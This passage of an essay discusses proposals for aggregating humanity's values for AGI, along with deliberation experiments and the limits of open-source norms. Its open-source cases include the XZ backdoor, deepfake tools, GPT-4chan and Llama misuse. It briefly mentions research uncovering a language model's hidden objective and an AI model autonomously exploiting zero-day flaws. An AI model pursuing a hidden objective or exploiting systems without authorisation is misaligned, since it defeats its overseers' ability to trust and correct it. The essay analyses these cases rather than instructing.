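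Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) applies this idea to the whole of humanity. It is what people would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had grown up further together. An AI would work this out by modelling people's minds, and would act only where their extrapolated wishes agree. Agreement would depend on how strong and clear the wishes are as well as how many people share them, so a strong, clear wish of 10 per cent of humanity might outweigh a weak, muddled preference of 60 per cent. It should also be easier for wishes to block an action than to bring one about. If people's wishes proved too chaotic to predict, the AI should stop safely instead of guessing. Yudkowsky meant CEV only as a starting point, which humanity's extrapolated wishes could replace with something better.

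Goertzel disliked the idea of a machine telling people what they really want. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, Fred wants to murder Steve out of hatred, but a Fred who had outgrown his hatred would be horrified, so the murder isn't part of his volition. Goertzel rewrote the example so that Fred wants to marry Susie because he unconsciously associates her with his mother. By the same reasoning, an AI could conclude that Fred doesn't really want to marry her.

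Goertzel's alternative, in the blog post *Coherent Aggregated Volition* (2010), starts with what people choose and believe now. Coherent aggregated volition (CAV) is a single set of goals and beliefs that does as well as possible on four criteria: logical consistency, compactness, average similarity to the sets that people actually hold, and evidence for its beliefs. One way to combine these is a weighted sum:

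score(S) = w₁ × consistency + w₂ × compactness + w₃ × average similarity + w₄ × evidence

Here S is a candidate set, and the weights w determine how much each criterion matters. Goertzel left open the weights and the measures of consistency, similarity and evidence. He expected people to argue about these settings, and considered this freedom "a feature not a bug". But whoever chooses the settings has a lot of influence over the result, so the founders' power returns through these technical choices.

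By 2012, Goertzel thought people were misreading "aggregated" as "averaged". He and Pitt proposed the name coherent blended volition (CBV), borrowing the idea of a conceptual blend from the cognitive scientists Gilles Fauconnier and Mark Turner. A blend combines the essential parts of several views into a compact, harmonious new whole. Each party must also agree that the blend contains enough of what matters to them.

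Goertzel and Pitt illustrate the difference between CEV and CAV with Bob Jones, who often strongly wants to kill all Martians but deeply aspires to be non-violent. CEV excludes this desire because Bob wishes he didn't have it. CAV excludes it because it is presumably rare and doesn't fit a compact, consistent account of what humanity values. Blending would require Bob to discuss it with other people, and he might settle for protection against Martians.

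If hatred of Martians were common, coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) would still exclude it, provided that the haters aspired to be better, while coherent aggregated volition (CAV) might keep it. The ability to exclude a common prejudice is the best argument for extrapolation. Yudkowsky pointed out that people once accepted slavery as normal, and that present-day morality probably contains errors just as bad. Goertzel conceded that CAV would inherit more of humanity's bad side, but he wanted the values to change as people changed, rather than have a machine skip ahead to the result it expected.

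Goertzel and Pitt also saw no strong reason to expect people's extrapolated wishes to converge. Goertzel had slight evidence that extrapolation might produce strange results. When he used a reasoning program to repair inconsistent beliefs one at a time, the resulting beliefs were sometimes very far from the original ones, even when a consistent set lay close by. He acknowledged that this wasn't quite the same process as coherent extrapolated volition (CEV).

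### Three people and a lake

The methods can give different answers. In one invented example, an AI looks after a lake, and three people must decide how many days in ten it should close the lake to swimmers. Ruth says none, because adults should take their own risks. Lena says two, because she worries about children on windy days. Omar says all ten, because his friend drowned there. None of them knows that the real danger is a hidden current, which runs about one day in ten.

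| Method | Result | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging | Close the lake four days in ten | (0 + 2 + 10) / 3 = 4 |
| Extrapolating | Close it one day in ten, when the current runs | With better information and more thought, all three would choose this |
| Blending | Never close it to adults, but warn every swimmer, keep children out when the current runs, and have a rescue boat ready | Each of them finds enough of their own view in it |

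The average, four, is a poor answer because nobody wanted it and it has nothing to do with the current. It is also only one of several possible compromises. Minimising the sum of the squared distances from the three opinions gives four, minimising the sum of the plain distances gives two, and minimising the largest distance gives five. Goertzel listed the method of averaging among the settings that CAV leaves open, though CAV would also take account of evidence about the lake, which this simple average ignores.

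Extrapolation gives the best-informed answer, but it assumes a lot about the three people, including that Omar would let go of his fear and that Ruth would accept a closure after thinking about the rescuers. If the AI is wrong about Ruth, it overrules her while claiming to act on her wishes. It could avoid some of this guesswork by telling everyone about the current.

That is close to what Goertzel and Pitt recommended. They thought a deep discussion would involve much of the same extrapolation as CEV, except that people would do it themselves. The blend in the table depends on such a discussion, because no calculation with the numbers 0, 2 and 10 would produce a rescue boat. But a discussion takes far more time than a vote, and Omar could still refuse the blend.

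### How people might reach a blend

Goertzel and Pitt doubted that the internet of 2012 would help much. It let people gather with others like themselves, encouraged very short messages, and showed people what they already agreed with. They wanted people who would not normally meet to discuss difficult subjects at length, including their feelings.

Goertzel and Pitt's main model was a method that Adam Kahane describes in *Solving Tough Problems* (2004). They credit it with helping to end apartheid peacefully in South Africa. People on opposing sides work together to imagine several possible futures in great detail. Goertzel and Pitt expected this to build mutual understanding, draw people away from abstract slogans, and produce ideas that nobody would have had alone. For example, a group choosing an AGI's goals might imagine an ordinary week in a town where the AGI runs the hospital. Someone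 who had insisted on "freedom" and someone who had insisted on "safety" would then have to say what should happen when a patient refuses treatment.

Moderated online discussion is a cheaper method. A good moderator removes insults and encourages respect, so people feel safe enough to say what they think. Even if they don't agree, they may learn exactly where their values differ.

In the Delphi method, a panel of experts submits views anonymously, a facilitator summarises them and identifies conflicts, and the experts respond in another round. Anonymity should make it easier for a panel member to contradict somebody famous. Goertzel and Pitt suggested that an AGI could act as facilitator, handle many more participants, and deliberately select people who disagree. But a panel of experts is still an elite, so the method is an odd choice for Goertzel and Pitt, who distrusted elites.

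Using an AGI as moderator or facilitator also creates a timing problem. People would need to agree on the values before building a powerful AGI, but the AGI that summarised their views would already have some values. Goertzel and Pitt partly recognised this, since they wanted the discussion tools to be ready in time for the first powerful systems. A weaker AI could do the summarising, but somebody would have to check it for bias.

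### Cox's case for negotiation

Goertzel and Pitt wanted people to negotiate the goals they would give an AGI. John Gray Cox went further and wanted the AGI itself to treat ethics as negotiation. He prefers "dialogical" ethics to universal principles. In this approach, nobody can know the right outcome in advance, because the people affected have to arrive at it together.

Cox draws on the practical literature on resolving conflicts, especially the negotiation handbook *Getting to Yes*. The book advises looking for the interests behind each side's stated position, inventing options that benefit both sides, judging those options by independent criteria, and dealing with personal relationships separately. Ruth, Lena and Omar did something similar when they stopped arguing about how many days to close the lake.

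Cox also replaces the Golden Rule with a "Rainbow Rule", which is to treat others as they want to be treated. The Golden Rule works well among similar people, but a superintelligent AGI that treated humans as it would like to be treated might give them something useless or terrible. Cox takes objectivity to mean impartiality, so a decision becomes more objective as it accounts for more of the people and interests involved.

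Ethics teaching would change too. Ethics courses often present a dilemma and make students choose a side. Cox describes a Harvard class in which Michael Sandel asked whether a doctor should kill a healthy patient to provide organs for four dying ones. A student suggested sacrificing one of the four, who would die anyway, to save the other three. Sandel remarked that this spoiled the philosophical point, but Cox thinks an AGI should learn to look for solutions like this.

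Cox also drafted a US law. Anyone applying for federal money to develop new AI systems would have to explain how the research might affect the chances of friendly and wise AI, then compare the results with that forecast in the final report. Agencies would spend at least 1 per cent of their AI research funds on ethical and social questions. The draft doesn't define "friendly" or "wise", because Cox wanted researchers to debate the definitions in public. It would apply only to federally funded work, so a volunteer project or a private company could ignore it.

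Cox admits that negotiators can agree on something that harms people who aren't in the room, and that some parties negotiate in bad faith. He recalls the Athenians demanding that the weaker island of Melos surrender, arguing that the strong take what they can. This is a serious problem for his proposal, because negotiation protects people best when each side can refuse, and a superintelligent AGI might not need anyone's consent. It would have to care about consent before it negotiated, so negotiation can't be the source of all its values.

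### Experiments in agreeing

Researchers have since tested some of these ideas. The one closest to blending is the "Habermas Machine", an AI mediator named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues tested it in experiments with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom (*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, 2024).

Small groups, usually of five, considered questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each person privately wrote a short opinion. One language model drafted many possible group statements, and another predicted how each member would rank them. The system then held a simulated election among the drafts. Members ranked the leading statements, wrote criticisms of the winner, and received revised versions.

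To compare the machine with people, the researchers trained one member of each of 75 groups as a mediator and offered a bonus for popular statements. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56 per cent of the time. Participants in other groups preferred the revised statement to the original about two-thirds of the time. Members' opinions also moved closer together, which didn't happen when people only exchanged views.

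A 56 to 44 split is a small margin, and the human mediators didn't get a round of criticism. Outside judges found the machine's statements clearer, but no better at including the minority's view. Still, the experiment shows that a machine can help strangers agree on wording in about 15 minutes per question, though not that they would accept that wording as binding rules for a powerful AI.

A second experiment did put public views into an AI. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, asked 1,002 American adults to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot. The participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, and the researchers removed duplicates and unusable entries to leave 275 statements. Software sorted the voters into two groups by their pattern of opinions. The researchers then scored each statement by multiplying the estimated share of each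 group that agreed with it:

consensus = (share of group A agreeing) × (share of group B agreeing)

Suppose group A is twice as large as group B. A statement supported by 86 per cent of each group scores 0.86 × 0.86 = 0.74. A statement supported by 99 per cent of A and 60 per cent of B also has 86 per cent support overall, but it scores only 0.99 × 0.60 = 0.59. The cut-off was about 0.72, so only the first statement would be included.

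The researchers turned the successful statements into principles and trained a model on them. About half the ideas overlapped with the principles Anthropic had written for its own models. The public's version put more weight on objectivity and accessibility for disabled people. The resulting model showed less social bias than one trained on Anthropic's principles in all nine categories tested, and did about as well in mathematics and language.

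*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that this process is still a kind of majority rule. The formula protects a minority only if the software identifies it as a group. If 5 per cent of the voters in each group find a rule intolerable and everyone else likes it, the rule still scores 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.90. The method also aggregates views more than it blends them, because it selects statements that people already like instead of asking opponents to create a new one. Huang and colleagues left the model to resolve conflicts between principles, which is often where people disagree most. They also had no direct measure of how faithfully the model followed the principles.

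OpenAI surveyed people in a wider range of countries for *Collective alignment* (2025). It asked about 1,000 people living in 19 countries to rank four possible replies to each of several sensitive requests. A model applying OpenAI's Model Spec ranked the same replies, and its rankings matched theirs about 80 per cent of the time. Most of the disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

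OpenAI treated this as consultation and kept the final decision for itself. It adopted some of the suggested changes, postponed others and rejected the rest. It didn't ask the participants whether the final proposals reflected their views, and it said that it was less likely to accept changes to rules higher in its chain of command. The public therefore had least influence over the most fundamental rules. OpenAI has since said in *Our approach to the Model Spec* that it is still investing in collective alignment.

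*Habermolt* (2026) proposes AI representatives that deliberate on people's behalf, to reduce the effort that deliberation demands. An AI mediator can summarise thousands of opinions, but people must still read, write and come back. Goertzel and Pitt imagined something similar in 2012, with an AGI that would consult profiles of people's beliefs and call in the people themselves on contentious issues. Using representatives would save a great deal of time, but Kahane's method works by changing the people who take part, and representatives might reach an agreement without changing what the people they represent think of each other.

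There is also a dispute about whether consensus is the right target. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports an argument by Volpe that optimising for consensus may conflict with people's freedom to reason together, and that Habermas did not make consensus the purpose of deliberation. Scoring a mediator on whether people endorse its statements favours vague statements. For example, almost everyone would endorse "The AI should respect human dignity", but it gives the AI very little guidance on assisted dying.

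### When agreement fails

Assisted dying is a hard case because there may be no blend of the opposing views that both sides would accept. One person thinks that helping a terminally ill patient to die is murder, and another thinks that refusing is cruel. They might agree on better pain relief and careful safeguards, but an AGI running a hospital must eventually help or refuse. Goertzel and Pitt accept that people sometimes have to agree to disagree. Yudkowsky's preference for blocking over acting would favour refusal, which is the outcome that opponents of assisted dying want.

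A project could let different communities use different settings, and OpenAI has raised the possibility of several defaults for its models. Separate settings suit questions such as how bluntly a chatbot should speak. They work much less well when one community's choice affects another, or when people inside a community disagree. The most realistic aim may be a short list of shared prohibitions and an agreed procedure for everything else, though people would still have to accept the procedure when it went against them.

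Other people never get to take part. The American experiment screened out anyone unfamiliar with generative AI, and OpenAI's participants had to read English. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?*, a later essay on the Habermas Machine, warns that language models may be worse at predicting the preferences of people who use non-standard English or other languages. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a study in which people were less willing to join a deliberation if AI ran it, especially if they were already sceptical of AI. Losing those sceptics would be a problem in a discussion about how AI should behave.

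Infants, animals and future generations can't take part in an agreement on values. Yudkowsky would begin with the people alive today and use their extrapolated wishes to decide whether to include chimpanzees. Programmers would then not make the choice, but the people already included would decide whether to include everyone else.

Finally, a fork can ignore the agreed values. Ed Porter, in a comment on Goertzel's 2010 post, wrote that neither CEV nor CAV would have much effect unless the people who build AGIs decide that it is in their interest, and gave the example of a Russian internet gang. Agreement does not stop such a gang, but it can help with people who would fork a project because its founders had ignored them. They have less reason to leave if they recognise enough of their own values in its goals. Yudkowsky likewise wanted to avoid giving people a motive to fight over an AI's starting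 values. He was less worried about terrorists than about brilliant, well-intentioned, well-funded researchers. Such researchers might fully endorse an agreement and still build a system that doesn't follow it.

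## Close-knit developers and shared rules of conduct

An agreement on values has no effect unless the people who build and use an AGI keep to it. Most open-source contributors have no employer or contract to hold them to such an agreement, so their projects rely heavily on community. Three separate claims about what a community can do appear in Goertzel and Pitt's case for open development, in Hibbard's, and in OpenCog's own statements:

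1. Many readers find errors that a few would miss.
2. Developers who know one another restrain bad conduct.
3. Shared norms influence how people use the finished work.

Goertzel and Pitt cited Linus's law, named after Linux's creator Linus Torvalds, in favour of public code. The law says that enough eyes make all bugs shallow. Goertzel and Pitt added that outside theorists can't find specific flaws in a design that a closed group keeps to itself.

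The claim about restraint comes mostly from Hibbard. He had worried about releasing Vis5D as open source, but none of his fears came true. Its mailing lists had "occasional foolishness" but never a flame war. He later released two more programs as open source.

OpenCog hoped its norms would influence what people did with its code. Its wiki gave the project's long-term goal as beneficial AGI, including "tools and protocols for AGI safety". On its About page, reproduced in P2P Foundation's *Open Cognition Project*, the project promised a "highly-inclusive approach to contributions" while enforcing code quality and a consistent architecture. These rules covered how people wrote the code, and the project's standard free-software licences let anyone run it for any purpose.

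Being highly inclusive also conflicts with being close-knit. A project that welcomes everyone gets more readers, but its members know one another less well.

### How many eyes are enough

Taken literally, Linus's law can never be wrong, because if a flaw survives, the code can't have had enough eyeballs. A simple formula makes it more useful. Suppose n people read a piece of code independently, and each has a probability p of noticing a particular flaw. The probability that at least one of them notices it is

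1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each reader has a 1 per cent chance of finding a flaw, the probability that at least one of them finds it is about 63 per cent with 100 readers and about 99 per cent with 500. But only people who read that part of the code carefully count as readers, and most people who use a program never look at its code. The calculation is also valid only if readers make different mistakes. If programmers all learn to overlook the same kind of error, each reader's chance of finding it is close to zero and extra readers hardly help.

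OpenSSL, a library that web servers use to encrypt connections, shows that far more people can use open-source code than read it. In 2014 researchers discovered Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL that let strangers read parts of a server's memory, sometimes including its secret keys. Russ Cox recalls in *Fifty Years of Open Source Software Supply Chain Security* that a handful of volunteers maintained the library at the time, only one of them full-time. Billions of dollars of commerce depended on it each year, but it received $2,000 in annual donations. Researchers estimated that an audit costing about $100,000 would have caught the flaw.

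Heartbleed embarrassed the industry into paying for more of this work, and OpenSSL became one of the most closely examined programs. Even so, its maintainers announced twelve previously unknown security flaws on January 27, 2026. *AI Found Twelve New Vulnerabilities in OpenSSL* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a company, AISLE, as reporting that its AI system originally discovered all twelve. OpenSSL's *Vulnerabilities 3.6* credits a researcher from another company, alongside two from AISLE, with finding at least one of them. Some of the flaws dated from 1998, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Autonomous System Uncovers Long-Standing OpenSSL Flaws* (2026).

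Later in 2026, Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Many were ten or twenty years old, and the oldest that Anthropic described was a 27-year-old bug in OpenBSD, an open-source operating system known mainly for its security. SecureWorld's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos Autonomously Discovers, Exploits Zero-Days* notes that the model also found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used open-source video program.

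This record counts against Linus's law as people understood it in 2012, because serious errors survived decades of public access, even in code that experts cared about. It doesn't favour secrecy either, because the model also found flaws in major closed operating systems such as Windows.

AI could make the law much more accurate. Anyone with a capable model can now have it examine every line of a public project, including the dull parts that volunteers skip. Attackers can do the same, so maintainers have to fix each flaw before somebody exploits it. Anthropic said at the time that it did not plan to release Mythos Preview to the public because of what attackers could do with it.

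It's less clear how much this would help with friendliness. Programmers agree that a server that reveals its secret keys has a flaw, but they might argue for years about whether an AGI that overrules a parent's preference for their own child has one. Many of the important errors in a system that learns also lie outside its code. The teams that uncovered a language model's hidden objective had access to its weights and training data, and they would have learned very little from reading the program that runs the model.

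In *Transparent AGI* (2016), Goertzel gave a different reason for wanting many readers. He argued that commercial goals, even harmless ones, lead a company's staff to overlook certain risks and promising ideas, while a varied group of volunteers is less likely to share one blind spot. In terms of the formula, he was arguing that outsiders make different mistakes. This is a better argument than one based only on the number of readers.

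He also thought the value of openness depends on how AGI turns out to work. If it needs only one simple trick, there is a reasonable case for letting a trustworthy group keep it secret. If it emerges from many components with different functions, a large community has much more to contribute, and companies probably couldn't keep the design secret for long because their employees change jobs. Today's language models fit neither description well. The programs that run them are fairly short, and volunteers who read code can't supply the data and computing power that training needs.

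### A contributor nobody had met

Frances Grodzinsky, Keith Miller and Marty Wolf argued in 2003 that open source makes individual programmers accountable. Because version control shows who wrote each line, a developer's peers can reject irresponsible work and hold its author to account. Widder, Nafus and colleagues (2022), in *Limits and Possibilities for “Ethical AI” in Open Source*, cite this argument and largely accept it for faults in the code itself. An attack on the XZ Utils project, which came to light in March 2024, challenges the argument.

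XZ Utils is a free file-compression program included in many Linux systems. Lasse Collin maintained it as an unpaid hobby. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) traces how somebody using the name Jia Tan began sending him small, harmless improvements in October 2021. In the spring of 2022, other people complained on the project's mailing list about slow progress and suggested that Collin hand the project over to somebody else. He answered that long-term mental health problems limited what he could do, and that Tan, who had been helping him privately, might take on a bigger role.

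The complainers were probably fake, since many of their email addresses never appeared anywhere else online. By the end of 2022, Tan could change the official code directly, and published a release for the first time in March 2023. In February 2024, after more than two years of useful work, Tan hid a backdoor in a new version. It would have let whoever controlled it run commands on many Linux servers without logging in.

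Andres Freund, a database developer at Microsoft, found the backdoor by accident. He noticed that logins on his test systems were using surprisingly high processing power and taking about 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3. He had also seen some odd error messages. Freund wrote in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (2024) that he first suspected one Linux distribution's copy, then realised that the original project was the source. Most distributions that had adopted the new version had put it only in pre-release software. Russ Cox thinks that after a few more months the backdoor would have been on sensitive systems all over the world.

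The project met Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf's condition, because the record showed which changes had come from Jia Tan. But that name had no reputation outside the project and no known employer, so exposure did little harm to the person using it. This kind of accountability works on people who will still need their reputation after they are caught.

XZ Utils was probably never close-knit. It had one exhausted maintainer, Collin, and a helper, Tan, whom he knew through messages. A group of friends who met in person would probably have been much harder to infiltrate. But a great many open-source developers know one another only online, through the quality of each other's work, and Tan's work was good. The attacker also exploited volunteers' feeling that they owe users prompt answers, using complaints designed to make Collin feel that he was failing in this duty.

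Hibbard's good experience with Vis5D is consistent with this, because few people would spend two years earning the trust of a group that makes software for displaying weather data. Many more would do it to gain secret access to the world's servers, and control of an AGI would be far more valuable.

Closed development has the same problem, as Goertzel and Pitt said it would. Russ Cox describes how attackers broke into Juniper Networks in 2012 and altered the secret code of a product that protects companies' communications, so that they could decrypt its customers' traffic. Juniper didn't disclose this until 2015. Freund, who was outside the XZ project, found the backdoor less than five weeks after its release, partly because he could inspect the public software and trace a half-second delay to its source. Freund was lucky, though, and two cases can't settle which approach is safer.

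Part of the backdoor was only in the packaged version that Linux distributions download, not in the code that the public could browse. Programmers are trying to solve this problem with reproducible builds, which let anyone rebuild a program from its public code and check that the result matches the download exactly. The Go programming language, whose development Russ Cox led for more than a decade, now has reproducible builds.

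Nothing comparable exists yet for large AI models. Checking that a set of weights came from the published code and data would mean repeating the training, which can cost millions of dollars, and even then small numerical differences would usually produce slightly different weights. Someone who secretly tampered with a model's training might therefore be harder to catch than Jia Tan, who altered a compression program.

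### What the deepfake developers could control

Widder and colleagues examined the claim about norms by interviewing eleven people involved in an open-source project for making deepfakes, videos in which software replaces one person's face with another's. A 2019 study had found that 96 per cent of the deepfakes online were pornography made without the subject's consent. The researchers chose this project because its leaders had publicly opposed such uses.

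The leaders stated publicly that the software was for ethical uses only. They banned pornography from their forum and chat server, where more than 500 people were often online at once, and expelled those who asked for help making it. Expulsion was a penalty because the software was hard to use well and beginners needed advice. Some of the professionals also wanted to improve their craft's reputation and were hostile to anyone who asked for pornographic tips.

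The leaders had almost no influence outside the forum, because anyone could download the software and use it without speaking to them. One leader said that refusing support was the best they could do, and that people with bad intentions were "not going to tell us". Another sometimes learned from automatic crash reports that somebody was making pornography. He acknowledged that he could arguably ban those users, but he gave priority to writing better code, which was also one of the community's norms. He tried not to look at what the videos were, because the reports helped him improve the software.

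The leaders considered adding a filter to stop the software from processing pornographic images. They decided against it because anyone could remove the filter, and they feared users would then move to a fork with no filter or rules of conduct. Another participant thought a filter would still stop many people, since most who want such videos don't care how the software works and couldn't alter it.

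He had a point, and the leaders may have given up on the idea too quickly. A safeguard can be worth having even if it doesn't stop everyone. But once one skilled programmer removes the filter and publishes the result, unskilled people can use that copy as easily as the original, so the filter's value depends on how hard the new copy is to find.

Widder and colleagues distinguish harm that comes from how developers implement a system from harm that comes from how people use it. Openness helps with faulty implementation because outsiders can inspect the code. One participant recalled a closed-source deepfake app that secretly used other people's computers to mine cryptocurrency, which anyone able to read the code could have spotted. Openness offers no similar help when somebody uses the software to make a pornographic video of a neighbour, because the software is working as its developers intended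 and nobody in the project can see it happen.

An AGI could cause harm because its goal system has a fault or because its owner replaces its goals. A fault is an implementation problem, which many readers of the code might catch. Replacing the goals is a use of the public code that the licence allows.

Most participants didn't think their own restraint would make much difference. The original face-swapping program had come from an anonymous Reddit user, several groups had already built on it, and somebody else would continue the work if this group stopped. Widder and colleagues contrast this with Hibbard's hope that benign developers would outcompete malicious ones, since competition led some participants to see restraint as futile.

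Outside pressure also strongly influenced the project's rules. Google had removed the project from its search results, GitHub, which hosted its code, had put it behind a login page, and the chat service Discord had banned some of its members. One leader said the public statements were a response to this treatment. So the norms did restrain people, but partly because large companies controlled services the project needed.

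### What happened to deepfakes after the study

The participants complained that a rival project openly linked to a pornographic site and had not faced the same restrictions. In 2024 GitHub banned projects that are designed for making sexual images of people without their consent or that encourage this "in any way" (*Synthetic Media and AI Tools*). GitHub still allows general-purpose tools.

The rule soon affected DeepFaceLab, a popular face-swapping project. According to *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026), the project's page had sent users for technical help to MrDeepfakes, a site that combined a forum for deepfake makers with a large collection of pornography. In the public discussion in GitHub's *Add Policy on Synthetic and Manipulated Media Tools*, DeepFaceLab's developer said that GitHub had told him to remove the links. He objected that they led only to the forum, and said he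 would offer his next program to "VIP customers" instead of releasing it to the public. *VICTORY! Microsoft’s GitHub Takes Concrete Steps to Combat Image-Based Sexual Abuse*, an announcement by the campaign group NCOSE, says that GitHub later removed DeepFaceLab.

MrDeepfakes shut down in 2025, a week after it became clear that the US Congress would pass the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which made publishing such images a federal crime. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, tested whether the law and the closure reduced deepfake pornography. They compared the deepfake sections of three other forums with a weighted mixture of sections for other pornography, which served as an estimate of what would have happened otherwise. Their findings suggest that the law and the closure may have changed when and where people made and shared deepfakes,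 without making them less common.

Civitai, a site for sharing image models, banned deepfakes of real people. About 5,000 deepfake models then reappeared on Hugging Face, the largest host of open AI models, according to reporting cited in *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025). Hugging Face also forbids such uses, but it relies on reports and moderators to find them. The non-profit AI Forensics says in Engadget's *Hugging Face reportedly plagued with AI models generating adult deepfakes* that the site still hosts tools for making such deepfakes.

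Some of the people Widder and colleagues interviewed had taken comfort in how hard it was to make a convincing deepfake, but that difficulty has mostly gone. In *The malicious technical ecosystem*, Ding and Suresh (2025) identified nearly 200 "nudifying" programs which, along with open-source face-swapping models, let people with no technical skill produce deepfakes within minutes. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) explains that making a new model of a particular person now takes little time, expertise or computing power. It identified almost 35,000 publicly available models of this kind, 96 per cent of them targeting women. According to its abstract, people had downloaded them almost 15 million times since November 2022.

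The bans may still have helped, since a tool that is harder to find will probably attract fewer casual users. But the developers' rules of conduct played almost no part in these events. The pressure came from hosting companies, campaigners and legislators, and even they mostly displaced the problem instead of solving it.

### Condemnation after release

The deepfake developers set their rules before most people arrived, but other researchers objected to GPT-4chan only after the model was public. In June 2022 Yannic Kilcher, who makes popular videos about AI research, announced that he had fine-tuned an open language model on more than three years of posts from 4chan's "Politically Incorrect" board, which is notorious for racism and abuse. He used bots running the model to post tens of thousands of messages on the board without telling its users, and put the model on Hugging Face for anyone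 to download.

The company restricted access to the model and then blocked it, but people had already downloaded it more than 1,000 times. Percy Liang and Rob Reich of Stanford University organised a public statement condemning what Kilcher had done, and more than 300 people signed it. They accepted that there might be good reasons to train a model on toxic speech, such as detecting it, but thought that releasing bots on unsuspecting people was plainly irresponsible. They acknowledged that AI researchers did not yet have agreed norms for releasing such models.

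Kilcher defended the project as a prank, asked his critics for evidence that it had hurt anybody, and pointed out that the model did better than some famous ones on a test of truthfulness. Nobody did show serious harm, and the board's users were used to offensive posts.

The condemnation may have discouraged other researchers, who need colleagues to hire them, review their papers and invite them to conferences. But copies of the model continued to circulate on other sites, and people who download one today may never have heard of the statement. Kilcher was also unusually easy to criticise, because he worked under his own name and published a video about what he had done.

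### Rules written into licences

A licence seems firmer than disapproval. Copyright normally forbids people to copy a program without permission, and a licence grants that permission on certain conditions. The copyright holder can sue users who break them. The GPL, which the deepfake project used, requires anyone who distributes a changed version to share its code on the same terms. Companies with legal departments take this seriously, so licences can influence what people do.

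Standard open-source licences deliberately place no conditions on what people use the software for. Free-software advocates call the freedom to run a program for any purpose "Freedom 0", and their movement's founder, Richard Stallman, opposes limiting it even for good causes. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the accepted definition of open source, also rules out any licence that discriminates against people, groups or fields of work. A licence that forbids military use therefore doesn't meet that definition.

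There are practical reasons for the rule. A large program may combine code from hundreds of projects, and if each had its own list of forbidden uses, nobody could be sure that a given use was legal. The restrictions might also reflect conflicting moral judgements. One project could forbid work on abortion and another work against it, and a hospital would have to avoid both.

Not all developers accept this. The software developer Coraline Ada Ehmke introduced the Hippocratic License, which adapts a very permissive standard licence but forbids uses that violate the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Model View Culture's *A Six-Month Retrospective on Ethical Open Source* reports that the Ethical Source Movement followed within two weeks. Its members argued that open source should no longer insist on absolute freedom for users, and that developers should have a say in how their work affects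 other people.

AI researchers developed similar "responsible AI" licences, usually known as RAIL. These typically let people use, alter and share a model, but forbid certain uses and require anyone who shares a modified version to keep those restrictions. BigScience, a large international research collaboration, released its language model BLOOM under one in July 2022. The image generator Stable Diffusion followed in August, with a licence that forbids uses including harassment. Stable Diffusion later became one of the two model families behind the 35,000 deepfake variants that *Deepfakes on Demand* counted.

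Stack Overflow's *Can you stop your open source project from being used for evil* (2022) argues that only some people who intend harm will care what a licence says. A hospital or a large company probably will, because it has a reputation to protect and assets a court could seize, but an anonymous person making deepfakes at home probably won't. Even when the offender is known, the copyright holder has to find out about the misuse, prove it, and pay for a lawsuit. The victim generally has no right to enforce the licence. It's also uncertain whether copyright protects a model's weights, since a computer generates them.

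A project that wants such terms should adopt them at the start. The deepfake project's leaders felt trapped by the GPL, although one of them had helped to choose it. By the time of the interviews, changing it would have required the consent of every past contributor, many of whom were anonymous. OpenCog also had standard licences and many contributors, so it would have faced much the same difficulty.

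Restrictive licences have not become the norm for AI models. DeepSeek released its R1 model under the permissive MIT licence in January 2025, and OpenAI chose the similarly permissive Apache licence for its gpt-oss models that August. Companies that want other businesses to adopt their models have good reason to avoid terms that would worry those businesses' lawyers.

### What Meta could do about Llama

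Meta publishes the weights of its Llama language models, but its terms forbid using them for warfare, military purposes or espionage. In November 2024, Reuters reported that Chinese researchers had nonetheless fine-tuned an early version of Llama to create ChatBIT, a military tool for gathering and processing intelligence. Some of the researchers worked at institutions under the Academy of Military Science, the Chinese army's leading research body.

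Meta replied that the Chinese military was not authorised to use its models and that doing so broke its terms. It also said that one outdated model mattered little to a country spending enormous sums on AI. Meta may well be right about the model's importance, since the researchers had used only about 100,000 military dialogues, very little data by the field's standards, and ChatBIT was probably not very useful to anyone.

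But suppose the model had been dangerous. Meta could have declared the researchers' licence void, but they would still have had their copy. It could have sued, but a Chinese court was unlikely to order the army to stop using a program, and an American court had no practical way to enforce such an order. Asking Hugging Face to remove ChatBIT would have achieved nothing if the researchers kept it on their own machines. Meta could have stopped publishing future models, but that would also have affected everyone who used Llama properly.

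A few days after the Reuters report, Meta announced that American government agencies and their contractors could use Llama for national security. This mattered to American defence contractors, which would not have risked breaking Meta's licence, but it made no difference to the Chinese researchers, who had already used the model without permission.

A developer who sells access to a model can enforce rules on its use much more easily than one who releases it openly. One participant in the deepfake study noted that apps that process photographs on the company's own servers can refuse nude pictures, because every picture has to pass through those servers. If the Chinese researchers had depended on a service run by Meta, the company could have closed their account the same day.

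### The people who write it and the people who run it

The developers of an open project can form a close community. They talk to one another, depend on one another's work, and have something to lose if the others stop trusting them. But anyone with a copy of the code and a suitable computer can run it, and most of these people will never meet the developers. How much a project can do about someone's bad conduct depends on what that person still needs from it.

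| Person | What the project can withhold |
|---|---|
| A contributor | Permission to change the official version, and the respect of the other developers |
| A user who needs help | Advice, and a place in the forum |
| A company that values its reputation | A licence its lawyers are comfortable with |
| A stranger with a working copy | Nothing |

Codes of conduct apply mainly to the people who develop the software. The AI Alliance, a group that promotes open AI, has one in which members pledge to keep their community welcoming, diverse and healthy. The *Code of Conduct* describes this community as one of both "practice" and "effort", so the pledge covers people who take part in the work but not those who only run the resulting software.

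A close-knit team on an open AGI project could therefore do a great deal to get the original system right. Its members could notice a colleague cutting corners, refuse a dangerous change, or persuade each other to wait for better tests. None of this would restrain a stranger who downloads the finished system, and that stranger needs less help from the team if the system is more capable and easier to use.

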